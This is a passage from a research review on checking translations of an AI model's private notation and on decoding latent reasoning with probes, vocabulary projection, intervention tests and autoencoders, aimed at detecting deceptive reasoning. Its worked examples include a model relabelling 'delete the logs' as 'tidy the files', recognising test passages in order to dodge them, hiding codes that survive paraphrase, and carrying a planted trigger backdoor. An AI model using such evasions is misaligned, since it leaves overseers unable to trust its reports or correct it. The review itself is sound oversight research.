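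Those judges were different models, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also tested two judges whose training differed only in its random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average across different models was 0.24. At a correlation of 0.375, ten judges provide about as much evidence as 2.3 independent ones. Exact copies share every weight, so their errors would probably be more correlated. If the correlation were 0.9, ten copies would provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent translators.

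These studies measured errors in judging answers, and errors in translation may behave differently. The formula also doesn't account for deliberate deception, where every copy might tell the same lie. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that a translation is true. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that at least one copy is wrong.

Using a related model instead of a copy has limited benefit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake, and especially overrate models from their own provider or family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. A strong model from another company may therefore make some of the same mistakes, and may also be worse at reading the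 encoding.

As a compromise, an earlier version of the monitored model could do the translation. If the developers saved it before training introduced a harmful aim, it would have less reason to lie, and it might already understand much of the notation. But the developers would have to know when the aim appeared, and the earlier version would misread any symbols whose meaning changed after it was saved.

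## Which tests can expose a false translation?

Overseers can test a translation even if they don't trust the translator. Suppose an AI agent working on a company's servers writes in its private notation that it will delete the logs of its actions. The overseers ask for an English version, and the agent writes "tidy the files". Five kinds of test might expose this false translation, and they differ in which lies they miss.

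### Translating back

Translating the English back into the notation can miss a false translation. The overseers could have a fresh copy of the model do this, then compare the result with the original. But if the model always translates the notation for "delete the logs" as "tidy the files" and reverses the swap on the way back, the result will match the original symbol for symbol even though the English is false.

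The same is true of any consistent relabelling. Let $f$ be the true translation into English and $\pi$ a reversible rule that swaps some English phrases for others. The model translates a trace $x$ as $\pi(f(x))$, and the return trip undoes both steps:

$$f^{-1}\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(f(x)))\big) = x$$

Since $\pi$ can be any reversible swap, the round trip can be perfect however false the English is. A perfect round trip does show that different traces received different translations. A model that described every suspicious trace with the same bland sentence would fail, because the copy couldn't recover each original trace from that sentence.

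Having an independent translator do the back-translation would close the loophole, because that translator would translate "tidy the files" as written. Overseers can find such a translator for a rare language, but anyone able to write a private notation could probably read it too, so the overseers could ask that person for the original translation instead.

Most of the evidence on round-trip translation concerns honest mistakes, where an error in one direction is seldom exactly undone by an error in the other. Research reviewed in *INVAR-Agri* (2026) found that round-trip scores based on meaning track human ratings well for whole translation systems but only weakly for single sentences. This makes the scores poorly suited to oversight, where one sentence may be all that matters. In one of the reviewed studies, translating back made 52 users more confident but did not improve their translations.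 In another, with physicians, it revealed a critical error in a medication instruction more often than automatic quality estimates did.

A failed round trip is also hard to interpret, because it tests two translations at once. *SemMT* (2020) checked 265 mistranslations by hand to find out which direction had gone wrong.

### Comparing translators

If several translators work separately, overseers can look for disagreements between them. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compared this approach with translating back, using English translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The researchers ranked 3,000 passages by risk. The top 20 percent contained 67.1 percent of the major errors when they ranked by translating back, and 71.0 percent when they used a score that combined the novelty of the source passage with a comparison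 against other models' translations.

The two methods found 139 and 147 major errors, with 128 in common, so running both adds little. About three-quarters of the flagged passages contained no major error. The sample also had unusually many risky passages, which makes such errors easier to rank.

Those models had no reason to agree on a lie, but copies of the monitored model might, and the previous section explained why their agreement is weak evidence. Overseers can make a joint lie harder by cutting the trace into pieces and giving each piece to a copy that can't see the rest. A copy that invents a cover story then has to guess what the others will write, and contradictions between the pieces would show that at least one translation is false. But if the model has a fixed habit of writing "tidy" for "delete", every copy shares it, so the substitution won't cause contradictions.

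A translator from another developer is less likely to share that habit, but a disagreement could mean either that the monitored model lied or that the translator misread the notation.

### Passages of known meaning

If overseers know what some passages mean, they can mix them in with the rest and check the translations. Suppose the model mistranslates a share $p$ of all passages at random. The chance that at least one of $k$ known passages exposes it is

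$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the model mistranslates $p$ = 2 percent of passages and the overseers test $k$ = 100, their chance of catching at least one mistranslation is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If the model gets all 100 right, they can be 95 percent confident that it mistranslates fewer than about 3 percent of passages like these.

However, a dishonest model wouldn't lie at random, so the subject of the known passages can matter much more than their number. The model in the previous section's example hid 18 of its 20 plans to cheat and translated the 980 harmless traces correctly. Testing it on a hundred harmless passages wouldn't expose it. If the test passages contained plans to cheat, it would mistranslate 90 percent of them, and testing it on two would expose it 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.1²).

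The model must also not recognise the passages as tests. If it recognises 90 percent of them and translates those correctly, the effective value of $p$ falls from 2 to 0.2 percent, and the chance of catching it with 100 passages falls from 87 to 18 percent.

Models may well notice text that isn't theirs. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning traces of nine open-weight models and let the models continue. About 15 percent of sentences in unedited traces expressed doubt. That share rose immediately after an insertion, and it rose slightly even when the inserted step was correct but came from another model. In one example, the model wrote "Wait", checked the step and accepted it. A passage that overseers wrote in a model's own notation might stand out in the same way, though these results don't show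 that the models knew their traces had been edited. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) directly studies whether models can tell, using traces that the researchers paraphrased, cut short or padded with an irrelevant step.

Known passages are even harder to obtain when only the model writes the encoding. Overseers could ask it to encode English sentences of their choice, but the model would then be producing the reference passages itself, and it can use the same relabelling when it encodes them and when it translates them back.

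Overseers could instead choose the encoding. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so people could read every trace. But a model's honesty about a cipher that people gave it is weak evidence of its honesty about a notation that they can't read.

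An overseer can also ask questions that can only be answered through a particular intermediate step, and assume that the trace contains that step. The ROT-13 study used questions like this, and its model correctly identified the person in 73.5 percent of traces and the state in 83.7 percent. An overseer who assumed that every trace contained the right person would have had a wrong answer key for about a quarter of the traces.

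Anwar and colleagues' cipher experiment suggests how to get incriminating passages. The model was assigned to hide a backdoor in a program it was writing, and its traces contained the secret input that would trigger the backdoor. Since the researchers knew this input, they could have recognised a translation that changed it. However, the model might translate more honestly when someone has requested the backdoor than when it has added one on its own initiative.

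### Predicting the next action

A forecaster can read the translation before the model acts and predict what the model will do. If the translation is "tidy the files" and the model then deletes the logs, the forecast was wrong. Prediction can therefore expose a false relabelling even when it translates back into the original encoding correctly.

The overseers should compare the forecasts with those of the same forecaster working without the translation. Suppose it is right 70 percent of the time without the translation and 85 percent with it, a gain of 15 points. Anwar and colleagues offer a way to judge whether that is enough, which is to compare it with what the model itself gains from the original trace:

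$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{reader's gain}}{\text{model's gain}}$$

If a copy of the model gains 20 points from the original and the forecaster gains 15, the gap is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25, so the forecaster misses a quarter of the benefit. The researchers applied the formula to traces, but it works equally well for translations. They also used it to train a small model to reword the coin-flip traces described earlier. They rewarded rewordings that narrowed the gap for a reader who didn't know the codewords without changing the original model's answers. After this training, the gap almost disappeared.

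The measure works only if the overseers can replay the trace, test the responses safely and see the effects during the test. It could miss a plan for next month, because that plan might have no effect on what the model does today.

The forecaster also has to take the words at face value. If it learns from past translations and the actions that followed, it will discover that "tidy the files" usually comes before a deletion, and it will make good predictions from a false translation.

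Even a translation that lets a naive forecaster predict an action can leave out the reason for it. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide from the summary alone. In the training data, English applicants always failed and Welsh ones always succeeded. When the researchers penalised any mention of nationality, the model learned to write about English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh ones in a positive one. An untrained copy that read the summaries predicted the right decision 88 percent of the time, as often as the trained model. But the summaries didn't help the trained model identify the applicant's nationality, the real basis for the decision. A translation could likewise say correctly that the model will delete the logs but give a false reason, such as that they were taking up space.

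High average accuracy can also hide rare lies, as in the previous section's example. The overseers need a separate score for the kinds of action that worry them, but they may have few examples to base it on.

### Replacing the trace

Overseers can also replace the original trace with the translation and let the model finish the task. If the model succeeds with the translation but fails with no trace, the translation probably contains what the task required.

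Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, developed a similar test with paraphrases. They chose three types of puzzle that a small model solved less than 20 percent of the time without written reasoning and more than 90 percent of the time with it. They then trained another model to reason in a codebook that replaced numbers and key terms, and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase its traces. If the model gives its answer a probability of $p$ after reading the original and $p'$ after reading the paraphrase, the score is

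$$\frac{\log p' - \log p}{-(\log p' + \log p)}$$

The score is 0 if the paraphrase makes no difference. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is about −0.91, which suggests the answer depended on the exact wording. An overseer could replace the paraphrase with the model's translation and would hope for a score near 0.

The score distinguished the codebook model from its original version, but on one type of puzzle the difference was clearest early in training and later faded. A developer who tested only the finished model might have missed it.

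A right answer reached from a translation is limited evidence that the translation is accurate, because a model that can repair bad reasoning could also reach the right answer from a false translation. Von Recum and colleagues edited models' reasoning on problems that all nine of their models could solve. Most of the models nearly always recovered, whether the edits were false mathematical facts or random characters. The two strongest models stayed above 99 percent accuracy when the researchers inserted five wrong steps in a row.

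The researchers also let one model finish another's trace. QwQ-32B got 97 to 99 percent of problems right, whichever of three models had started the trace, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 65 to 67 percent right. Accuracy depended much more on which model finished the trace than on which started it, so overseers should use tasks that the model can barely solve with its full trace.

A translation can also fail a test without being false. The most consistently damaging edit in this study was a paraphrase that kept the meaning. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, with only about 8 percent of sentences expressing doubt. Most of them also wrote much less and made more mistakes. A faithful translation that dropped every "wait" might do the same harm. In an Anthropic experiment on Claude, *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad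 like we do*, asking the model to split its thoughts into marked blocks was enough to lower its accuracy on maths problems by 7 percent.

That experiment relied mainly on retraining, to avoid distracting the model mid-task. The researchers paraphrased 10,000 correct maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and trained the underlying base model on them. Training on the paraphrases worked almost as well as training the same base model on the original traces. Training on empty traces, or on traces that only counted from 1 to 3,000, gave poor results, so the content of the traces mattered.

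Anwar and colleagues object that some hidden codes survive paraphrasing. A base model might also fail to learn a code from the original traces, and both versions would then score alike even if the first model had relied on the code. In an earlier study, *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer. It reduced accuracy on maths questions only slightly, but performance on general instructions fell by 8 percent.

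All of these experiments replaced English with other English, or a codebook with a paraphrase of it. If overseers use the monitored model's own translation, the relabelling problem returns, because the model that wrote "tidy the files" can decode the phrase and continue as before. Having a sufficiently capable trusted model finish the task would avoid this.

Sheffield and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a model uses "good" to mean "bad" and paraphrasing its text leaves the code intact. They doubt that training would produce an elaborate version of this code by chance. But a few such swaps might be enough for a model to deceive its overseers.

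### Translation without parallel texts

These tests all check a translation that already exists. With enough traces, overseers might work out the translation themselves, even if they don't know what any passage means. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible. Its motivating example is whale communication, but the theory assumes very little about the source language.

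The method starts with a large set of candidate translators. Each one turns all the source texts into English, and a language model rates how plausible the results are. The method then picks the translator with the most plausible output overall:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{1}{\rho(f_\theta(x_i))}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_m$ are the source texts, $f_\theta$ is a candidate translator and $\rho$ is the plausibility rating. In the paper's illustration, a reader has three Welsh sentences and four English ones about which animals eat which. One Welsh sentence contains *siarc* twice, and the only English sentence that repeats an animal is "sharks eat sharks". The reader can infer that *siarc* means "shark", then work out the other words from the sentences they share with it.

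To go undetected, a false translation has to remain plausible across every text. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine adversaries who each mistranslate one paragraph. If only one of them changes a reef to an ocean basin, the paragraphs become inconsistent. If they all make that change, the text places sea turtles at the bottom of the deep ocean, and GPT-3 assigned that version a probability about a thousand times lower than the true one. Similarly, if a translation always replaced "delete the logs" with "tidy the files", some translated trace would eventually contain an implausible statement, such as that nobody could recover the files after the model tidied them.

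The theory requires that the true translator is among the candidates and that the language model gives every true translation a nonzero probability. The main version also assumes that different source texts have different translations. Goldwasser and colleagues calculate how many texts the method needs under two simplified models of language.

In one of them, every text states a link between two things, such as which animal eats which. The share of wrong translations is at most roughly proportional to

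$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m}}$$

where $n$ is the number of things that English can name, $r$ the number that the source language mentions, $d$ the average number of links per thing and $\alpha$ the agreement between the two languages about those links, from 0 to 1. More texts reduce only the second term. Doubling the number of links per thing halves the first, and halving the agreement makes it four times as large. A language with more to say about each thing is therefore easier to translate.

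The other model assumes no grammar at all, only that some share $\alpha$ of possible texts is nonsense in both languages. With 99 percent probability, the share of wrong translations is then at most

$$\frac{6}{\alpha}\,\max\!\left(\frac{1}{m}, \frac{16}{|T|}\right)\ln\big(600\,|\Theta|\big)$$

where $|\Theta|$ is the number of candidate translators and $|T|$ measures how many different texts the source language contains.

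Suppose a notation has 64 symbols, each standing for one of 64 known meanings. There are 64! (about 10⁸⁹) ways to match them, and the formula uses the logarithm of that number. If a tenth of all texts are nonsense and the notation can express at least 20 million different texts, roughly 1.3 million traces are enough to keep errors below 1 percent. A developer could generate that many. But if the translator has to be a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the same formula gives about 67 trillion traces. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so in the worst case no method could work with far fewer.

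A model's private notation meets some of these conditions better than whale calls do. The model learned from human text, so its traces and English probably have a lot of common ground. Developers can also generate traces in bulk. They know which task and actions go with each trace, and the theory doesn't use that information.

Other conditions are doubtful. A simple codebook can't describe words whose meaning depends on context or shifts during training, as "Redwood" did in o3's traces. Reasoning that uses concepts people lack may have no true English translation. The plausibility rating could favour innocent readings, because a language model that assigns sabotage a low probability will rate "tidy the files" higher until enough other details contradict it. The theory assumes a fixed source language, but a model with information about the decoder might change how it writes.

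The bounds also leave out the time needed to search the candidates, which could be enormous. Goldwasser and colleagues tested their theory only on artificial languages, and the one built from links had about ten things to name. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) applies unsupervised translation to codes that AI agents develop among themselves, which are closer to a model's private notation.

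Fluent English would not prove that the method had worked because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, two parties could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Overseers would still have to compare the translations with what the model did. Latent reasoning would be even harder to translate, since the theory starts from text, and a translator for vectors of thousands of numbers would probably have to be a large network itself.

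## Has anyone managed to read latent reasoning from outside?

Researchers have partly managed to read latent reasoning from outside. In small models that do school maths in latent steps, they can often find the intermediate results in the activations without asking the model anything. They have also trained a detector for one kind of planted misbehaviour, and shown that a 26-billion-parameter model can work from little more than the readable part of its vectors. None of these studies has recovered an unfamiliar plan from a large latent reasoner.

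### Three tools and one sum

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) includes a word problem about the total time Carmen spends on puzzles. She takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) with Coconut, which feeds a model's top-layer vector back in as its next input, and then gave it this problem. The model answered 70 without writing any working.

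The simplest tool is vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens. To write a word, a model multiplies its top-layer vector by a table $W$ that has one row for each token, and this gives every token a score. An overseer can do the same with a latent vector $z$ that the model never turned into a word:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wz)$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. (The full formula also rescales $z$ first.) For Carmen's problem, the projections looked like this:

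| Position | Most probable token | Other numbers from the solution that the paper lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a formatting mark | 3, 10, 30 |
| 2 | 30 | |
| 3 | an end-of-text mark | |
| 4 | a formatting mark | 5, 8 |
| 5 | 40 | |
| 6 | a formatting mark | 30 |
| 7 | 70 | |

The numbers 3 and 10 appear just before their product, and so do 5 and 8. But the top ten tokens at these positions also include 300, 44 and "whereas", so someone who didn't know the solution would have to pick it out from many irrelevant tokens.

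A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from the vectors. A researcher could collect vectors from thousands of problems like Carmen's and label each one by whether the first product is above 25. Training then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring

$$\sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

close to 1 when it is and close to 0 when it isn't, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Unlike projection, a probe can pick up information that no single word expresses. But it can detect only what the researcher has labelled, and it needs correct labels to learn from.

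Both tools reveal what information a vector contains, but the model may not be using that information. A researcher can test this by altering a latent step, for example by replacing the vector at position 2 with one from a run in which the first product was 40. If the model relies on that vector for the crossword time, its answer should change from 70 to 80. If it still answers 70, it must be getting the crossword time from somewhere else, such as the question.

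### Finding the steps of a calculation

Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated the search for steps like Carmen's. They trained GPT-2 Small and a one-billion-parameter Llama model with Coconut and CODI, which trains the latent reasoner to be more like a teacher that is given the written solution. Their program took a known solution and worked backwards from the answer, checking whether each number was among the top ten tokens at a suitable position. It ignored plus and times signs because the projections rarely contained them.

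In the GPT-2 model trained with Coconut, the program found the standard solution behind 54 percent of correct answers. This rose to 65 percent when other valid solutions were counted, and to 93 percent when the program could also take the starting numbers from the question instead of from the vectors. By that most lenient count, the other three models scored 65 to 71 percent. They scored only 8 to 17 percent when the program had to find the starting numbers in the vectors, because these models mostly stored results without the numbers used to calculate them.

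With ten tokens at every position, some matches could occur by chance, so the researchers also searched for the solutions to five unrelated problems of the same length. They found at least one of these only 2 to 8 percent of the time. They also found a correct solution in 24 to 36 percent of the cases where the model gave a wrong answer, so a readable correct solution doesn't guarantee that the model followed it.

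An overseer usually has no known solution to search for. For that case, Dilgren and Wiegreffe have a second method, which takes the most probable number at each latent step and lists the calculations that could have produced it. It then tests each candidate by changing the question. If the 30 in Carmen's problem came from 10 × 3, changing 3 crosswords to 4 should turn it into 40. The researchers made three such changes for each step. In the GPT-2 model trained with Coconut, they verified a full line of reasoning behind 93 percent of correct answers when at least one of the three changes had to succeed, and behind 67 percent when all three did. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower.

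This method worked only on problems whose numbers were all different and each fit into a single token, which left 460 test problems. Moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model also lowered the Coconut success rate by up to 49 points, while the CODI rate changed by at most 8 points.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, looked for a direct correspondence between latent and written reasoning in models of up to 8 billion parameters. They recorded a model's activations at the end of each written step, then trained a linear map (in effect, one table of numbers) to predict those activations from the latent vectors. The map raised the similarity between the latent vectors and the activations by 0.61, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When they projected the latent vectors onto the vocabulary, the top token matched the written step 38 percent of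 the time.

The evidence does not establish their conclusion that latent vectors are faithful, compressed versions of the written steps. A latent vector also contains information about the question, which the map could use to predict a typical written solution. Training the same kind of map on the activations from the question alone would show how much the latent steps add.

### Do these steps produce the answer?

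Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether readable patterns are specific to latent reasoning. They compared Coconut and CODI with the kind of control that Coconut's developers had used, a model with filler ("pause") tokens in place of the vectors. The control showed the same patterns. On logic problems, it also appeared to search through several possible paths, which Coconut's developers had attributed to the vectors. On arithmetic, its decoded tokens matched an intermediate result more often than CODI's did.

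The team also removed the latent steps to see how much accuracy each model lost. All the models are versions of GPT-2 Small, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | ProsQA (logic) | Latent steps removed | GSM8k (school maths) | Latent steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut with its training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
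| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

On the logic problems, the latent steps hardly mattered. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that their latent reasoners rarely needed any latent steps to settle on an answer, while models that reasoned in writing needed 47 to 98 percent of their steps. An overseer who decoded an impressive search from the latent vectors would be reading steps the model could do without.

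Coconut's fall from 35.7 to 7.7 percent on arithmetic when its latent steps were removed suggests that those steps are essential. But part of the fall may come from a lack of training without them, since Coconut always has latent steps by the end of its training. The version with mixed stages kept training on other formats, including fully written solutions. It did better when the latent steps were removed, perhaps because it went back to writing out its working. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models to answer directly, with written steps, or with latent steps. On arithmetic, direct answers scored within a point of latent reasoning for both Coconut models. For CODI, they scored 5.9 points lower with GPT-2 and 2.4 points higher with Llama.

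A model that can manage without its latent steps may still use them when they are there. To test this, Aswal and colleagues ran each model on one question, then ran it on a different question while inserting activations saved from the first run. Let $D$ be the distance between the model's output probabilities and those of the first run. The score is

$$\text{IE} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{with the saved activations}}}{D_{\text{without them}}}$$

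A score of 1 means the saved activations fully restored the original output, and 0 means they had no effect. On logic problems, inserting the latent steps had essentially no effect. On arithmetic, inserting all the latent steps together restored the output of the Coconut and CODI models better than inserting the activations from the question did. Inserting single steps had only small effects.

The latent steps therefore influence the answer in arithmetic, at least as a group. But the decoded numbers may not be the cause, because each inserted vector also contains everything the projection leaves out. Aswal and colleagues found that the influence is concentrated in a small part of each vector, but they identified that part by its effect on the model's predictions, not by whether anyone could read it.

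Chang and colleagues report a weaker effect from removing latent steps but draw a stronger conclusion. Deleting all of the steps changed only 10.7 percent of answers. Coconut lost 28 points in the table, so at least 28 percent of its answers changed, and the two teams' models must therefore depend on their latent steps to different degrees. The teams also trained their models differently and deleted the steps in different ways, and either difference could be the reason.

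Chang and colleagues changed more answers, 21.5 to 24.1 percent, by nudging an early latent vector towards the correct answer. But they chose the direction for its effect on the answer, so the result shows that the vector can steer the model but doesn't show much about what it normally contains. Transplanting latent steps from one problem into another changed 2.5 percent of answers, compared with 95 percent when they transplanted written reasoning. They argue that the latent steps still transferred a plan, because the output moved towards the other problem's answer in 48.3 percent of cases. If that figure counts every small shift in probability, chance alone would give about 50 percent.

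Dilgren and Wiegreffe disagree with Aswal and colleagues largely because the two teams made different comparisons. Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared the right solution with unrelated ones and found the match was real. Aswal and colleagues compared latent reasoners with other models and found the match wasn't unique to latent reasoning. Both findings can be true, because a pause token also passes through all the model's layers, so the model has a chance to work out that 10 × 3 is 30. For an overseer, it matters more whether the model uses the decoded 30 to reach its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say their methods don't prove that it does, because they changed the question, not the vector.

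### Detecting bad reasoning without reading it

An overseer may only need to know that something is wrong. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained GPT-2 Small on 10,000 short social scenarios, using Coconut's method to replace the written reasoning with latent steps. Ramjee also planted two trigger tokens, "arming" and "release". During training, prompts with only the arming trigger came with immoral reasoning and a moral action, while prompts with both triggers came with immoral reasoning and an immoral action. The release trigger did nothing by itself.

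The finished model chose the moral action 94.2 percent of the time with no trigger, 91.7 percent with the arming trigger and 12.4 percent with both the arming and release triggers. An overseer can therefore add the release trigger to find out whether the model was armed, without interpreting its vectors.

Ramjee trained a probe to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the release trigger. The model's actions differ between these two kinds of run. He then tested the probe on a comparison it hadn't been trained on, between runs with only the arming trigger and runs with no trigger, where the actions are nearly the same. Guessing would be right half the time.

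| Latent step | Accuracy on the comparison used in training (%) | Accuracy on the unfamiliar comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2 | 89.4 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 84.7 |
| 3 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| 4 | 93.4 | 71.2 |
| 5 | 91.2 | 64.8 |
| 6 | 88.7 | 58.3 |

Ramjee suggests that the model plans something immoral in its early steps and suppresses it later. A simpler explanation is that the probe only detects traces of the arming trigger, a token that appears in one set of prompts but not the other in both comparisons. Such a probe would do well on both, and would do worse at later steps if the traces faded. Ramjee's design prevents the probe from succeeding by detecting the release trigger, but not by detecting the arming trigger. He could test this explanation with a third token that appears just as often in training and has no connection with immoral reasoning.

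The unfamiliar cases were also fairly close to the familiar ones, with the same model, the same kind of scenario and the same planted behaviour. Even if the probe remained 89.4 percent accurate in real use, false alarms would be a problem. Suppose 100 traces in 100,000 contain misaligned reasoning and the probe is equally accurate on traces with and without it. The probe would catch about 89 of the 100 but also flag about 10,600 harmless traces, so fewer than 1 percent of the traces it flagged would contain misaligned reasoning.

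A probe can also work on latent steps that were not modelled on written ones. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a looped model built by Geiping and colleagues that learned to use its loops without examples of what each one should do. They trained a classifier to predict from the latent steps whether the answer would be right. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right run above a randomly chosen wrong one, was close to 1.0 on school maths and about 0.8 on Python programming.

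The classifier improved as it received more steps, up to a plateau, whereas Ramjee's probes did best on the first step, so an overseer can't assume the useful signal is always in the same place. The classifier's output is also only a prediction, with no explanation, and some of its success may come from recognising which problems are hard. It would help an overseer decide which answers to check, but it wouldn't show what the model was doing.

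### A larger model with vectors made from words

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma has 26 billion parameters and produces text in an unusual way. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, studied what it passes from one revision to the next, which is the current tokens and one vector for each position. That vector is a weighted average:

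$$s_i = \sum_{v} p_i(v)\, e(v)$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$ at position $i$, and $e(v)$ is the vector that represents $v$. If the model gives "cat" 70 percent and "dog" 30 percent, the combined vector is 0.7 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.3 times the vector for "dog".

If these vectors count as unreadable, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is up to 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on. If they count as readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The larger figure assumes all 48 revisions, and the model usually stops after 12 to 16.)

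Engels and colleagues tested which figure is fairer by removing most of the information from the vectors while the model was working. At each position, they kept only the tokens with a probability above 3 percent and replaced the rest with a uniform background. The model's scores on coding, maths and science tests didn't fall. Keeping only the eight most probable tokens worked too. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the model had to work without the removed information. However, the remaining tokens kept their exact probabilities, which could carry more information than a list of words. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, a follow-up analysis, reports that the model still performs well with only the single most probable token, with rare exceptions.

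The researchers then used 800 prompts from real chats to check whether the surviving tokens made sense. With the 3 percent cut-off, more than 85 percent of the tokens matched or resembled the final text within ten positions, even in the earliest revisions. The standard for resemblance was loose, since it covered a token's 50 nearest neighbours. With the eight-token rule, many tokens in the later revisions neither matched nor resembled the nearby final text. The researchers suspect that these tokens are noise but can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

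Monitors that read only the finished text did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4. But most of the DiffusionGemma answers they read spanned many blocks, and the model writes its blocks in order, much as an ordinary model writes tokens. We don't yet know how well a monitor could follow reasoning within a single block.

The finished text can omit a necessary step in the model's calculation. In one example, the researchers asked for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told the model to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. In some runs the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms and then replaced it with "Gold", so the 3 appears only in the intermediate revisions. A monitor could read those as well, but it would have much more text to process. Even at one token per position, 12 to 16 revisions of a 256-token block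 come to between 3,072 and 4,096 tokens.

### Would these methods work on a frontier model?

Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research consider work like the DiffusionGemma study worthwhile, but doubt that it can fully replace a readable chain of thought. They also predict that it will become less effective as models grow. They offer no experiment to support this, and the studies above barely test it. The Coconut results became much harder to verify from 124 million to one billion parameters, while the CODI results hardly changed. DiffusionGemma is far larger and still fairly readable, but its vectors are built from token vectors, so its readability is weak evidence about designs that pass their activations on directly. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning based only on final answers, could make such a model much more opaque.

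These methods may also work better on these models than they would on others, because of how the models learned to reason. Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that this could be why their vectors are so easy to decode. Ramjee's model also started from written reasoning. Huginn is the exception, but the method used on it only predicted whether an answer was right and did not show the reasoning behind it. A company that trained a latent reasoner mainly by rewarding correct answers would have less reason to expect its vectors to correspond to words.

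School maths is also unusually easy to decode, because an intermediate result is often a single token and a researcher can check whether it is the right number. A plan to delete a log doesn't fit in a single token. Projection might show "delete" among the top ten tokens at some step, but the same word could appear if the model had considered deleting the log and decided not to.

A useful next experiment would apply the DiffusionGemma test to a latent reasoner whose vectors aren't built from words. Researchers could reduce each latent vector to its few most probable tokens and let the model finish the problem. If its accuracy held up, an overseer could be fairly confident that the readable part was enough for the task. If accuracy collapsed, the model would probably be depending on information that vocabulary projection discards, although the drop might also have occurred because the altered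 vectors were unlike those the model normally processes.

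## Can a separately trained decoder be trusted?

Vocabulary projection gives an overseer a few tokens for each vector, and a probe can detect only what its training labels covered. Several research groups have instead trained language models to describe activations in sentences. These descriptions are more convenient, but they can be fluent and wrong, and the decoder often starts as a copy of the model that the overseer doesn't trust.

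### From activations to English and back

Nobody knows in advance what an activation means, so nobody can mark a decoder's description right or wrong. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, gets around this by checking whether another model can rebuild the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of one model:

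- The target is the model under study. The researchers freeze it, run text through it and record its activations at one layer.
- The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. It keeps just the layers up to the one where the researchers recorded it.

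If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the explanation, $AV$ the verbaliser and $AR$ the reconstructor, training tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\,\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\,\big]$$

The reconstruction error is the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns directly from this error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good reconstructions.

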